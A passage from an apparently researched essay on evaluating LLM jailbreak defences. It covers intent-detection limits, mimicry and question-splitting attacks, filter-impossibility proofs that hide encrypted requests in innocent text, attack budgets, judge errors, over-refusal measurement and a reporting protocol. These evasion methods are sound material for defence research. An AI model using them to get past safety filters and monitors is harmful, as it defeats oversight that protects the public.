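≤ Σ [M(x) − B(x)], summed over prompts with M(x) > B(x), = d

The inequality holds because f(x) lies between 0 and 1. The first sum is largest if the detector always flags prompts that are more common among malicious users and never flags the rest.

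If the distance is 0.10 and a detector flags 5% of honest prompts, it can catch at most 15% of malicious ones. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 senders, the detector would flag at most 15 malicious people and about 5,000 honest ones. The bound applies to any detector that works from the prompt alone, however long it reasons.

Role-play jailbreaks are very different from what honest users write, so a detector can catch nearly all of them with few false alarms. But an attacker who knows the defence can make their prompts harder to distinguish from honest ones by writing as honest users do.

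Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, report results that fit this. They had a language model rate each prompt from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and blocked anything below 2. They tried eight jailbreak methods on 11 models, each protected by a second copy of itself. Three methods produced prompts that resembled ordinary questions or scenarios, and on average 50% to 75% of these got past the filter, depending on the method. For each of the other five methods, the average was at most 16%.

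The eight methods differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the resemblance caused the higher pass rates. Xu and colleagues also did not measure how many honest requests their filter blocks, and the distance can't be estimated from the catch rate alone.

### The price of imitation

Computer security researchers studied this kind of imitation long before chatbots. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) examines a program that looks for break-ins by monitoring system calls, the requests that running software makes to the operating system. The program records every run of six consecutive calls during normal operation and later treats unfamiliar runs as signs of an attack. The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works. A mimicry attack is then possible exactly when there is a harmful sequence of calls that the detector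 would not flag.

Wagner and Soto started from a published attack on a file server and used a search program to pad it with system calls that have no effect. No padding worked, because three of the attack's calls never fitted into a sequence found in the database of normal behaviour. They therefore reduced the attack to adding a hidden administrator account, without opening an interactive session. The search program stretched the new version's eight calls to more than a hundred, none of which would have raised an alarm. They checked this sequence against the database but did not run it as a live attack.

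Imitation was somewhat inconvenient for this attacker but had few other drawbacks, partly because the detector ignored the details of each call and so couldn't distinguish reading a library file from overwriting the password file. Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors record those details, and that anyone proposing a new detector analyse how an attacker could evade it.

Attackers can lose much more by imitating honest users when the target is a chatbot. An impersonator who sends the notary's question gets the notary's answer, which is a list of documents that anyone can find elsewhere. The proof above makes this argument more precise if f(x) is instead the harm that a malicious person could do with the reply to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same two lines then show that the average harm from replies to malicious prompts exceeds the average for honest prompts by at most d. If the average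 harm is 0.02 for honest prompts and the distance is 0.10, the average for malicious prompts is at most 0.12. As attackers get harder to detect, the replies they receive get closer to those that honest users receive.

This is a good reply to the claim that ambiguity makes intent-reasoning defences useless, but it has two gaps. First, some honest users need dangerous material, so a criminal who copies a malware analyst's request gets the analyst's answer and loses nothing by imitating. Second, the calculation covers only one reply at a time, and harm can build up over many replies.

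### Harmful goals in innocent parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who exploits the second gap by asking for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and then assembling them. Each part has legitimate uses, so checking one answer at a time gives no grounds for blocking any of them. However, the attacker must know how the parts fit together. For example, a model that supplies single letters supplies the parts of every harmful text, but only someone who already has the text can put them in order.

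How much such an attacker gains is therefore a matter for measurement. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had a small model split up a hazardous question, put the pieces to a larger model, and use the replies to answer the original question. The questions were multiple choice and covered biology and chemistry. If the small model's confidence in the correct answer rises from p₀ to p₁, the score is

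leakage = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

The factor p₁ gives more weight to useful knowledge. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores only 0.02, though both are ninefold. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, split questions scored 0.95 for leakage on biology, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak attack PAIR. Split questions also triggered the content filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry, the difference in leakage between the two methods with the same attacker could easily have been due to chance.

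*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 harder biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, weak models get wrong, and strong models that are willing to answer get right. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, 18.7% with the best jailbreak, and 50.6% when the questions were split. On several models that refuse less, such as o3-mini, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting.

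Brown and colleagues also found that, on questions the strong model would answer directly, splitting the question gave worse results than asking it whole. But GPT-5 refused so many direct questions that the attacker gained far more from splitting than it lost.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues work out how much usefulness a defence loses by preventing such leakage. If the replies are independent given what the attacker already believes, k replies leak at most k times the limit for one. To keep the total from 20 replies below 1, a defence must hold the expected leakage per reply to 0.05. Their proposed defence does this by withholding replies at random. If the most revealing reply could leak 0.5, the defence can answer only 10% of the time, so honest users also lose 90% of their answers.

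### What the impossibility theorems prove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some filters must fail because they have too little computing power. Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects, can't inspect the model's weights when in use, and has to let innocent prompts through. For any varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from the innocent ones.

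The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The harmful prompt looks like innocent text, but an encrypted request replaces the random choices that normally determine its words. The constructed model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter doesn't.

The total variation bound limits even detectors with unlimited computing power. In the puzzle construction, by contrast, a filter with enough time could find the hidden request. The construction also defeats the argument that attackers must give something up to imitate honest users, because the model answers a request that no honest user would have put in the text.

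Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a public key, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no prompt filter that runs in polynomial time can work, even one slower than the model. Another theorem covers output filters when judging whether a reply is harmful is itself intractable. Another covers filters that rewrite prompts, and relies on watermarks that survive the rewriting.

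These theorems rule out any general method that guarantees safe filtering for every possible model. They don't show that filters must fail on today's chatbots, since nobody is known to have built those to decode hidden requests. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they constructed is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The main theorem also doesn't apply directly to Intention Analysis, where the model does its own analysis, or to SENTINEL, which uses the model's internal states, but this doesn't show that either defence is safe.

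*LLM Censorship*, by Glukhov and colleagues, presents two more limits. They first use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. A real defence can refuse programs it can't assess, so in practice this means more refusals. The second limit applies to checks that look only at the reply. Suppose the model can carry out any reversible rewriting that a user asks for, and the check doesn't know which rewritings the user can undo. Any reply could then be a rewritten version of a harmful one, so a consistent check has to allow everything or nothing. They note that this result doesn't cover checks that also consider the prompt, as prompt–response verification does.

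### What more information adds

The total variation bound applies to whatever information a defence receives. Extra information can increase the distance between honest and malicious users but never reduce it.

Conversation history can make honest and malicious users much easier to tell apart. Suppose each user sends ten independent messages, and the distance between the honest and malicious distributions is 0.10 for each message. The distance between whole histories could then be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. At a 5% false positive rate, the maximum catch rate could rise from 15% to as much as 70%. The actual gain may be much smaller, particularly if the attacker sends many innocent messages in between.

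Brown and colleagues measured how much reading a user's prompts together helps to detect a harmful question split across them. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On single prompts, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on the same kind of attack. A larger model scored 0.71 on single prompts and 0.86 when given up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. An attacker could still raise the false-positive rate significantly by mixing in many innocent questions. The method also requires the attacker to keep using one account.

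These figures show why a detector's failure is poor evidence that two groups are indistinguishable. The bound implies that no AUC can exceed ½ + d − d²/2, where d is the distance between the groups. The untrained classifier's AUC of 0.60 requires a distance of only about 0.11, but the trained classifier's 0.76 requires at least 0.31, so the untrained classifier missed most of the difference. Neither figure describes real users, though, because a program produced both the harmful and the harmless prompts by splitting up exam questions.

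Whether a flag is right also depends on when it comes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents. On split requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 over whole transcripts. Pramod and colleagues then gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. An earlier flag interrupts someone whose requests have so far led to nothing harmful, and a later one comes too late to help. All the monitors did poorly on this measure.

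Account information helps if it is hard to fake. Anyone can type "I am a notary", but a verified professional account takes more effort to obtain. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, which give trusted users permissions that others lack. Verification can establish someone's role, but it doesn't rule out misuse, because a notary can steal an identity and a criminal can take over a notary's account.

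An output check adds no information about the sender, because the model computes its reply from the prompt. Two people who send the same words to the same system receive replies from the same distribution. The check is still useful for limiting harm, because it shows what the sender is about to receive.

### Scoring the harm rather than the person

A test could score whether a defence guesses the user's purpose correctly or whether it gives harmful help. Intent labels in benchmarks are usually based on the prompt's wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) classifies prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the prompt alone, and its classifier sometimes labels arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. Human annotators accepted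 the intent labels at least 97.8% of the time, which is possible because the wording of each version conveys its purpose. The benchmark tests whether a model adjusts to a stated purpose, which is a useful ability, but a malicious user can send the benign version.

Requests are harder to label when their wording leaves the purpose open. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 candidate requests and kept only those on which all three agreed. The final 150 include 50 that they agreed were ambiguous. Labelling a request "ambiguous" avoids a false choice, but it doesn't settle how a model should reply. When Xu and colleagues surveyed ordinary users about ambiguous everyday requests, answers varied between people and between requests, and many users wanted the model to answer some of them despite the potential for misuse.

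A test can avoid guessing whether the user is honest or malicious by scoring the content of the reply. Uppaal and colleagues rate each reply for harm and helpfulness, and an unsafe reply gets no credit for being helpful. They found that general answers to risky questions were often unsafe even without step-by-step detail, because they could reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Replies that turned the question into a safer one and answered that concretely were unsafe much less often. A judge therefore shouldn't assume a vague reply is safe.

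Content labels can also be too broad or too narrow. Xu and colleagues' judge counts information as harmful if someone could plausibly misuse it, which might include the list of identity documents. A judge that reads one reply at a time will pass the reply to every part of a split request.

Measuring added capability deals with both problems. It means comparing what an attacker can achieve with and without the model's help, as Brown and colleagues do when they subtract a weak model's score from the attacker's. The list of documents adds almost nothing, while the combined replies to a split request count in full. This measurement takes a lot of work. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and ended up with 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. The baseline also changes, because the same reply adds less once freely available models can produce it.

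| What the test labels | Same words from two users | Request split into innocent parts | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's intent | Two conflicting labels for one input | Every part counts as malicious, however innocent it looks | The tester has to infer or invent a purpose |
| The content of the reply | One label per reply | Each part passes on its own | Freely available information may count as harmful |
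| Added capability | One score for a given attacker | The combined gain counts | The baseline is costly to measure and changes over time |

A test can therefore specify a right answer to the identity question without knowing who asked it. Let π be the share of senders who are malicious, b the benefit of an answer to an honest sender, and a the added harm from an answer to a malicious one. Answering does more good than harm if

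(1 − π)b > πa

If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, the model should answer unless the added harm from that sender is more than 999 times the benefit to each honest one. By this rule, it should provide a list of identity documents but refuse to give working instructions for a biological weapon, even if nearly everyone who asks is honest. Testers will disagree about the numbers in less extreme cases, but they can state their estimates before the test and apply them to every defence.

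On this basis, an attack succeeds if all the replies within the attack budget together give the attacker harmful help that was not already easy to get. A defence that gives the impersonator the same list as the notary has not failed, even though it misjudged the impersonator.

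## What makes a comparison between defences fair?

A developer choosing between two defences wants to know which one attackers would find harder to beat. One way to compare them is to send both the same attack prompts. Another is to have attackers put equal effort into beating each one, so the prompts will differ. These two methods can rank the defences in opposite orders.

### The same prompts or the same effort

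*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence, also called TERM, with seven others on three models, using prompts from seven families of jailbreak. On each model, every defence faced the same prompts, so that any difference in results would come from the defence. TERM tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while it writes. If the spread stays well above its level when the model read the prompt, TERM weakens or reverses part of the calculation in one layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 3.0% of attacks succeeded against TERM, compared with 8.1% against AdaSteer, the next best defence.

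Reusing the same prompts takes little effort and lets a tester compare defences prompt by prompt. On Qwen3-14B, TERM blocked 103 of 650 attack prompts that had worked without it, but it also let through 56 that the undefended model had blocked. An average would show only the net gain of 47. A tester who sent each system different prompts could not identify the 56 new failures, which are a good place to look for weaknesses that the defence itself creates.

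However, nobody wrote these prompts to beat TERM, and Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. The GCG prompts also worked on only 12% of tries against the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, so even a useless defence would have looked good against them there. A shared set of prompts can also favour one defence. If a tester finds prompts by attacking defence A and then uses them on both A and B, B will probably look stronger because the search fitted the prompts to A.

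Allowing attackers equal effort against each defence is closer to how they work in practice than reusing the same prompts, since they can write new prompts when the old ones fail. In the o1-preview experiment by Zaremba and colleagues, testing only with transferred prompts would have made the highest level of thinking look much safer than it was.

But effort is hard to equalise. Nasr and colleagues changed both the benchmark and the attack from one defence to the next, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. Even with one benchmark, a team might spend a month designing an attack on one defence and an afternoon on the next, and equal query counts wouldn't show the difference.

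Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they measure comparable quantities and each ASR measures its quantity validly. They liken comparing mismatched quantities to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one.

I think developers choosing a defence should rank the options by how they perform when attackers put equal effort into breaking each one, because developers need to know what an attacker could achieve. Testing the defences on identical prompts is more useful for explaining why one did better.

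### A design that uses both

A tester can get both comparisons from one set of searches:

1. Fix the model, the harmful goals and the final judge.
2. Run the same list of attacks against each defence and against the undefended model, with the same number of tries per goal.
3. For each defence, add an attack designed to beat it, and allow the same number of researcher hours for each design.
4. Save the best prompt that each search found for each goal.
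5. Send every saved prompt to every system, including the one it came from.

Suppose this produces the following ASRs for two defences:

| Where the search ran | Saved prompts sent to A (%) | Saved prompts sent to B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended model | 10 | 15 |
| Defence A | 40 | 5 |
| Defence B | 8 | 25 |

A looks better on the prompts from the undefended model. But when each defence is tested on prompts from its own search, A fails on 40% of goals and B on 25%, so B is better. The remaining two figures show that the prompts transfer poorly, which suggests that the defences have different weaknesses.

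An attacker may use any of these prompts, so the tester should also report the share of goals on which at least one of them worked. If prompts found against B get past A on goals where the search against A failed, that search was too weak, and A's ASR understated the risk.

With 100 goals and 200 tries per goal, each attack needs up to 60,000 tries across the three systems. Sending the saved prompts from one attack to all three takes only 900 more, so comparing the systems on identical prompts adds little work.

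### How the budget changes the ranking

If each try has a probability p of success and tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

ASR after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single try succeeds with probability p = 1% and the attacker makes k = 200 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A defence that stops 99% of single tries would therefore fail on most goals against an attacker who makes 200 tries at each.

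Tries are rarely independent, mainly because some goals are easier than others. Suppose each try against defence A has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. Against defence B, each try has a 20% chance of success for 30% of goals and no chance for the rest.

| Tries per goal | Defence A, ASR (%) | Defence B, ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 26.8 |
| 36 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
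| 200 | 86.6 | 30.0 |

A looks six times as good after one try but almost three times as bad after 200. A developer could see this from a curve of ASR against the number of tries, but not from any single number. The curve would also show whether the ASR was still rising when the tester stopped.

The randomness of the model's replies matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts repeatedly while varying the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. The average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts varied much more. At higher temperatures, many prompts work some of the time, and an attacker can resend them. The original tests of Intention Analysis and those by Yeo and colleagues used no randomness, so neither covers an attacker who resends prompts.

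There are other reasons the tries in a search aren't independent. Later tries are more likely to succeed if the search learns from its failures, but they add little if it keeps rewording the same bad idea. A company may also end a long search by closing suspicious accounts. The formula shows how much retries could matter, but a tester has to measure how the success rate actually changes with the number of tries.

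Money or hours work better than number of tries on the horizontal axis, because they are easier to compare across attacks. One PAIR try includes a call to an attacking model that rewrites the whole prompt, while one step of a suffix search changes a few tokens. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours isn't secure in the cryptographic sense, where an attack needs more computation than anybody has. It may still deter an attacker without such a cluster, and a cost curve would show that.

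### What a small test can rule out

Many of these papers test 100 goals and report an ASR of zero. The 95% upper limit on the true ASR is then about 3%, as it was for the GCG prompts against Intention Analysis, because (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equals 5% when p is about 3%. With no successes in n goals, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 goals.

This limit applies only to the budget tested. Suppose none of 100 goals was achieved with one try each, and the true success rate p is right at the limit, so that (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. An attacker with 200 independent tries at a goal would then fail with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. Zero successes in 100 single tries is therefore compatible with an attacker who almost always succeeds within 200 tries.

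Small differences between defences mean little with only 100 goals per defence. If one defence fails on 0 of 100 goals and another fails on 3 of a separate 100, two equally good defences would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time. More tries per goal would not help much, because they give no information about goals outside the sample. Testing both defences on the same goals helps, because the tester can then count the goals on which only one defence failed.

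### Over-refusal at a matched setting

A defence that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a fair comparison also has to report how many harmless requests each defence refuses. Dang and colleagues removed parts of TERM and produced two versions that would rank above every rival on ASR alone, though both refused most harmless requests. Without the step that accumulates its warning signal over time, TERM let through 6.0% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 8.1% for AdaSteer, but refused 83.4% of harmless requests. Without the comparison with the original prompt, it let through 6.3% of attacks and refused 77.8% of harmless requests.

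A fair comparison fixes the over-refusal rate and compares ASRs, or fixes the ASR and compares over-refusal rates. SENTINEL makes this fairly easy because its threshold can be adjusted. Chen and colleagues tested it on 2,000 questions from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. For each model, the table compares SENTINEL with the rival defence that refused the fewest of these questions. The ASRs are averages over seven attacks. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances in its internal states.

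| Model | Refused with no defence (%) | Refused with SENTINEL (%) | Refused with rival (%) | ASR, SENTINEL / rival (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.8 | 34.0 | 23.5 (RPO) | 2.4 / 4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.4 | 29.7 | 38.8 (LAT) | 1.9 / 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7 | 24.7 | 67.9 (Circuit Breakers) | 2.9 / 5.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.3 | 20.8 | 32.4 (RPO) | 4.4 / 10.9 |

On three of the models, SENTINEL stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless questions. On Llama-2 it stopped more attacks but also refused more harmless questions, so we can't tell from the table which defence is better there. Raising SENTINEL's threshold until it refuses 23.5% of harmless questions, the same as the other defence, and then rerunning the attacks would show which is better against those attacks.

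How often a defence refuses harmless requests depends heavily on which requests are tested. SENTINEL refused about 3% or fewer of ordinary questions, but between a fifth and a third of the harmless questions in OR-Bench. Testing only ordinary questions would have missed most of the refusals that people such as nurses or security staff would face, because their honest questions often sound alarming.

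Yeo and colleagues measured over-refusal with 250 harmless questions from XSTest, which includes the question about how to "smash" an exam. Intention Analysis substantially increased refusals. Intent-FT reduced them to below the undefended model's rate on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, though not on Qwen. Intent-FT also had lower ASRs under search, so it is the better defence on those two models, however much weight a developer gives to over-refusal. However, refusals were counted by matching refusal phrases, which misses useless replies that don't contain one.

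A defence can also lower the quality of answers without causing a refusal. Two of the rival defences that Dang and colleagues tested, ROSE and Self-CD, refused 9.5% and 6.3% of the harmless requests on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.6% for the undefended model. But on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a language model acting as judge preferred the defended model's answers to the undefended model's less than 3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

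Intention Analysis had a smaller effect of this kind. With the defence, Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval against a fixed reference model fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%, and GPT-3.5's from 80.3% to 76.6%. None of the other five models lost more than 3.4 points. The three models with the largest falls also had the highest win rates without the defence. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern is a reason to measure the loss again on today's much stronger models.

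Zhang and colleagues describe the overall effect on helpfulness as not significant. On Llama-3-8B, though, the safety gain over the self-reminder, a simpler method, hardly justifies a loss of 9.2 points. The average ASR was 0.06% with Intention Analysis and 0.13% with the self-reminder, and the whole difference came from about five of the 1,560 DAN prompts. Yeo and colleagues found that the self-reminder also has side effects on some models, cutting GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, by 34.1 points while barely changing Qwen's.

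Some papers combine attack blocking and over-refusal into one score. Dang and colleagues subtract the percentage of harmless requests refused from the percentage of attacks blocked. On Qwen3-14B, TERM raised this score from 69.8 to 71.7 even though over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. The score weights the two percentages equally, which few developers would accept if nearly all of their users are honest. Reporting both percentages lets developers apply their own weights.

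Each defence should also get the same amount of tuning, on data that plays no part in the final test. In TERM's sensitivity tests, the settings used for the main results on Llama are also the ones with the lowest refusal rate on XSTest, one of the two benchmarks behind the main over-refusal figure. This suggests that the researchers may have tuned TERM on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues tried three wordings of Intention Analysis on 1,600 SAP200 prompts. With Vicuna-7B, about 5 attacks succeeded with the published wording, 47 with the second and 82 with the third. A gap this large could easily reverse a ranking, although there is no sign that they chose the published wording for its score, since it wasn't the best on the other two models.

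### When the judge decides the ranking

Jiang, Li and colleagues note in *SceneJailEval* that studies using different judging methods often report inconsistent ASRs, even for the same data and models. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found large differences between automatic judges when comparing them with human majority votes on 596 replies. Precision is the share of the replies a judge flags that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

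These figures determine the reported ASR:

reported ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

If the true ASR is 30%, the classifier would give about 35%, and the chat model with the lowest recall would give about 2%. A paper that used the classifier for one defence and this chat model for another could make two equally good defences look very different. The formula assumes that precision and recall stay the same on the new test, but they may not. Precision in particular falls when harmful replies are rare, as they should be with a good defence.

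Two ways of scoring the same attack may disagree about whether SENTINEL helps. Chen and colleagues scored every attack with the HarmBench classifier and with StrongREJECT, a model that grades how harmful a reply is. For a prompt-rewriting attack called FewShot on Llama-2-7B, SENTINEL reduced the attack success rate measured by the classifier from 18.3% to 4.3%, but the average StrongREJECT grade rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The 3.2 may be a misprint, because it is far out of line with the classifier's figure and two other models in the same column have identical grades of 40.59.

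Another case doesn't depend on that number. Against PAIR on Mistral-7B, the ASR measured by the classifier was about eight times as high with Circuit Breakers as with SENTINEL (16.3% and 2.0%), but the StrongREJECT score was only about twice as high (6.5 and 3.3).

Attacks can also exploit a judge's mistakes. The formula for repeated tries applies to false alarms as well as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 200 independent tries against a model that never gives harmful help would produce an apparent ASR of 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines an attack called Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful. The attack's ASR fell considerably after correction for the judge's precision.

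People labelled 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and only 1,437 of them (22%) seem to have been harmful. The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, which contradicts its own counts. Four other judges then scored a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

This result probably overstates how bad the judges are on ordinary replies. People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so it had wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the sample, and other judges were likely to do the same. For the same reason, we can't tell from the study how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. The warning about long searches still holds, because a long search collects harmless replies that judges flag as harmful.

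Using one judge for every defence doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because defences change how replies sound. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A defence that makes the model apologise before it complies could therefore score better than it should. The phrase list used in the original tests of Intention Analysis had a similar weakness. Intent-FT replies begin by describing the user's aim, and for an attack this description may contain alarming words, which could lead a judge to score the defence worse than it should.

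Text written to influence the judge is a more direct threat. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that such text can substantially inflate the scores language models give, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. None of the defences tested against this manipulation was best in every respect.

Better criteria should help. Jiang and colleagues divide harm into 14 types and apply different tests to each, because factual accuracy matters for instructions to commit a crime but hardly at all for hate speech. Their judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.995 on a public benchmark and 0.917 on their own harder one. These scores are strong, but they were measured on fixed collections of replies and may not carry over to replies selected by a search.

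The safest approach is to check the judge separately for each defence. People who don't know which defence produced a reply should label a random sample of flagged replies and a random sample of unflagged ones. The first sample gives the judge's precision, and the second shows how many harmful replies it missed. The second sample needs to be large, because even if 100 unflagged replies all turn out to be harmless, up to 3% of all unflagged replies could still be harmful, which may exceed the reported ASR for a strong defence. The attack search should also use a different judge from the final scoring, so that prompts that only exploit the search judge's errors don't count as successes.

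### Testing by outsiders

An outside tester has less reason than a defence's developer to stop after a weak attack. Public competitions attract many such testers, but the number of successful attacks against each defence is a poor way to rank them. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. We can't conclude that spotlighting was weaker without knowing how many people attacked each defence and for how long.

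Paid testers allow more control because the same people can attack every defence, in random order and for a fixed number of hours, without knowing which defence they face or who built it. This separates differences between defences from differences in the testers' skill. Giving the testers the full design in a second round would then measure how much that knowledge helps.

Counting hours is also useful when nobody breaks the defence. Suppose ten testers spend eight hours each on a defence and none breaks it. If breaks occur at a constant average rate of one every m hours, the chance of none in 80 hours is e^(−80/m). That chance is 5% when m is about 27, so testers of that skill would probably need at least 27 hours per break on average. At $100 an hour, that is about $2,700 per break. This is a modest claim, but a developer can compare it with what a misuser might gain.

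The first successful jailbreak usually takes the most effort. Once somebody has found a template that works on many goals, others can copy it in a minute. Outside testers should therefore report both the time to the first success and the share of other goals on which the same template works.

To compare defences fairly, outsiders need either the code or an account that the company won't close during the test. They also need permission to publish what they find, because if the company can veto bad results, readers will see only the good ones.

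### A reporting protocol

The following list is for a defence that reasons about intent. Each item would have prevented, or at least exposed, a problem in a published test.

| What to report | The problem it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| The exact version tested, and which outputs the user and the judge see | Chen and colleagues counted harmful text in the first call of Intention Analysis as a leak, although the original design hides that text from users |
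| Which system each attack prompt came from, and whether the defence was running during the search | Zhang and colleagues don't specify this for AutoDAN, the attack that did best against Intention Analysis on Vicuna-7B |
| The same attack's results on the undefended model | TERM's GCG prompts worked on only 12% of tries against undefended Qwen |
| ASR at every number of tries up to the limit, with costs in money and hours | The layered defence of Bayoumi and colleagues failed on 9.7% of goals under replay and 45.0% within ten tries |
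| Separate results for attackers with and without knowledge of the design | Knowing how MELON works raised the ASR from 76% to 95% |
| Results for every saved prompt on every defence | Prompts found at other levels of thinking made o1-preview's highest level look much safer than direct attacks did |
| Numbers of successes and goals, with 95% limits | No successes on 100 goals still allows a true rate of about 3% |
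| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and the quality of ordinary answers, at the settings used for the attacks | SENTINEL refused about 3% of ordinary questions on Llama-2 but 34% on OR-Bench, and ROSE ruined answers without refusing many |
| How the developers chose the settings, and on what data | Rewording Intention Analysis raised the number of successful attacks on Vicuna-7B from about 5 to 82 |
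| The judge's precision and recall for each defence, based on labels from people | Gao found recall between 0.06 and 0.974 on the same replies |
| Code, replies and failed attacks, released to outsiders | JBShield's developers released no code for their adaptive attack, and a later attack beat about half of the goals |

If a defence reasons about intent, the tester should also save the inferred intent for each attempt. An attack can succeed because it misled the analysis or because the model complied despite a correct analysis, and these failures need different fixes.

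A team that can't do all of this should cut the number of attacks or rival defences before it cuts the harmless requests or human labels. Testing fewer attacks makes the result narrower, but readers can see that from the list of attacks. Without harmless requests and human labels, a defence can score well by refusing honest users or confusing the judge, and the reported ASR wouldn't show it.
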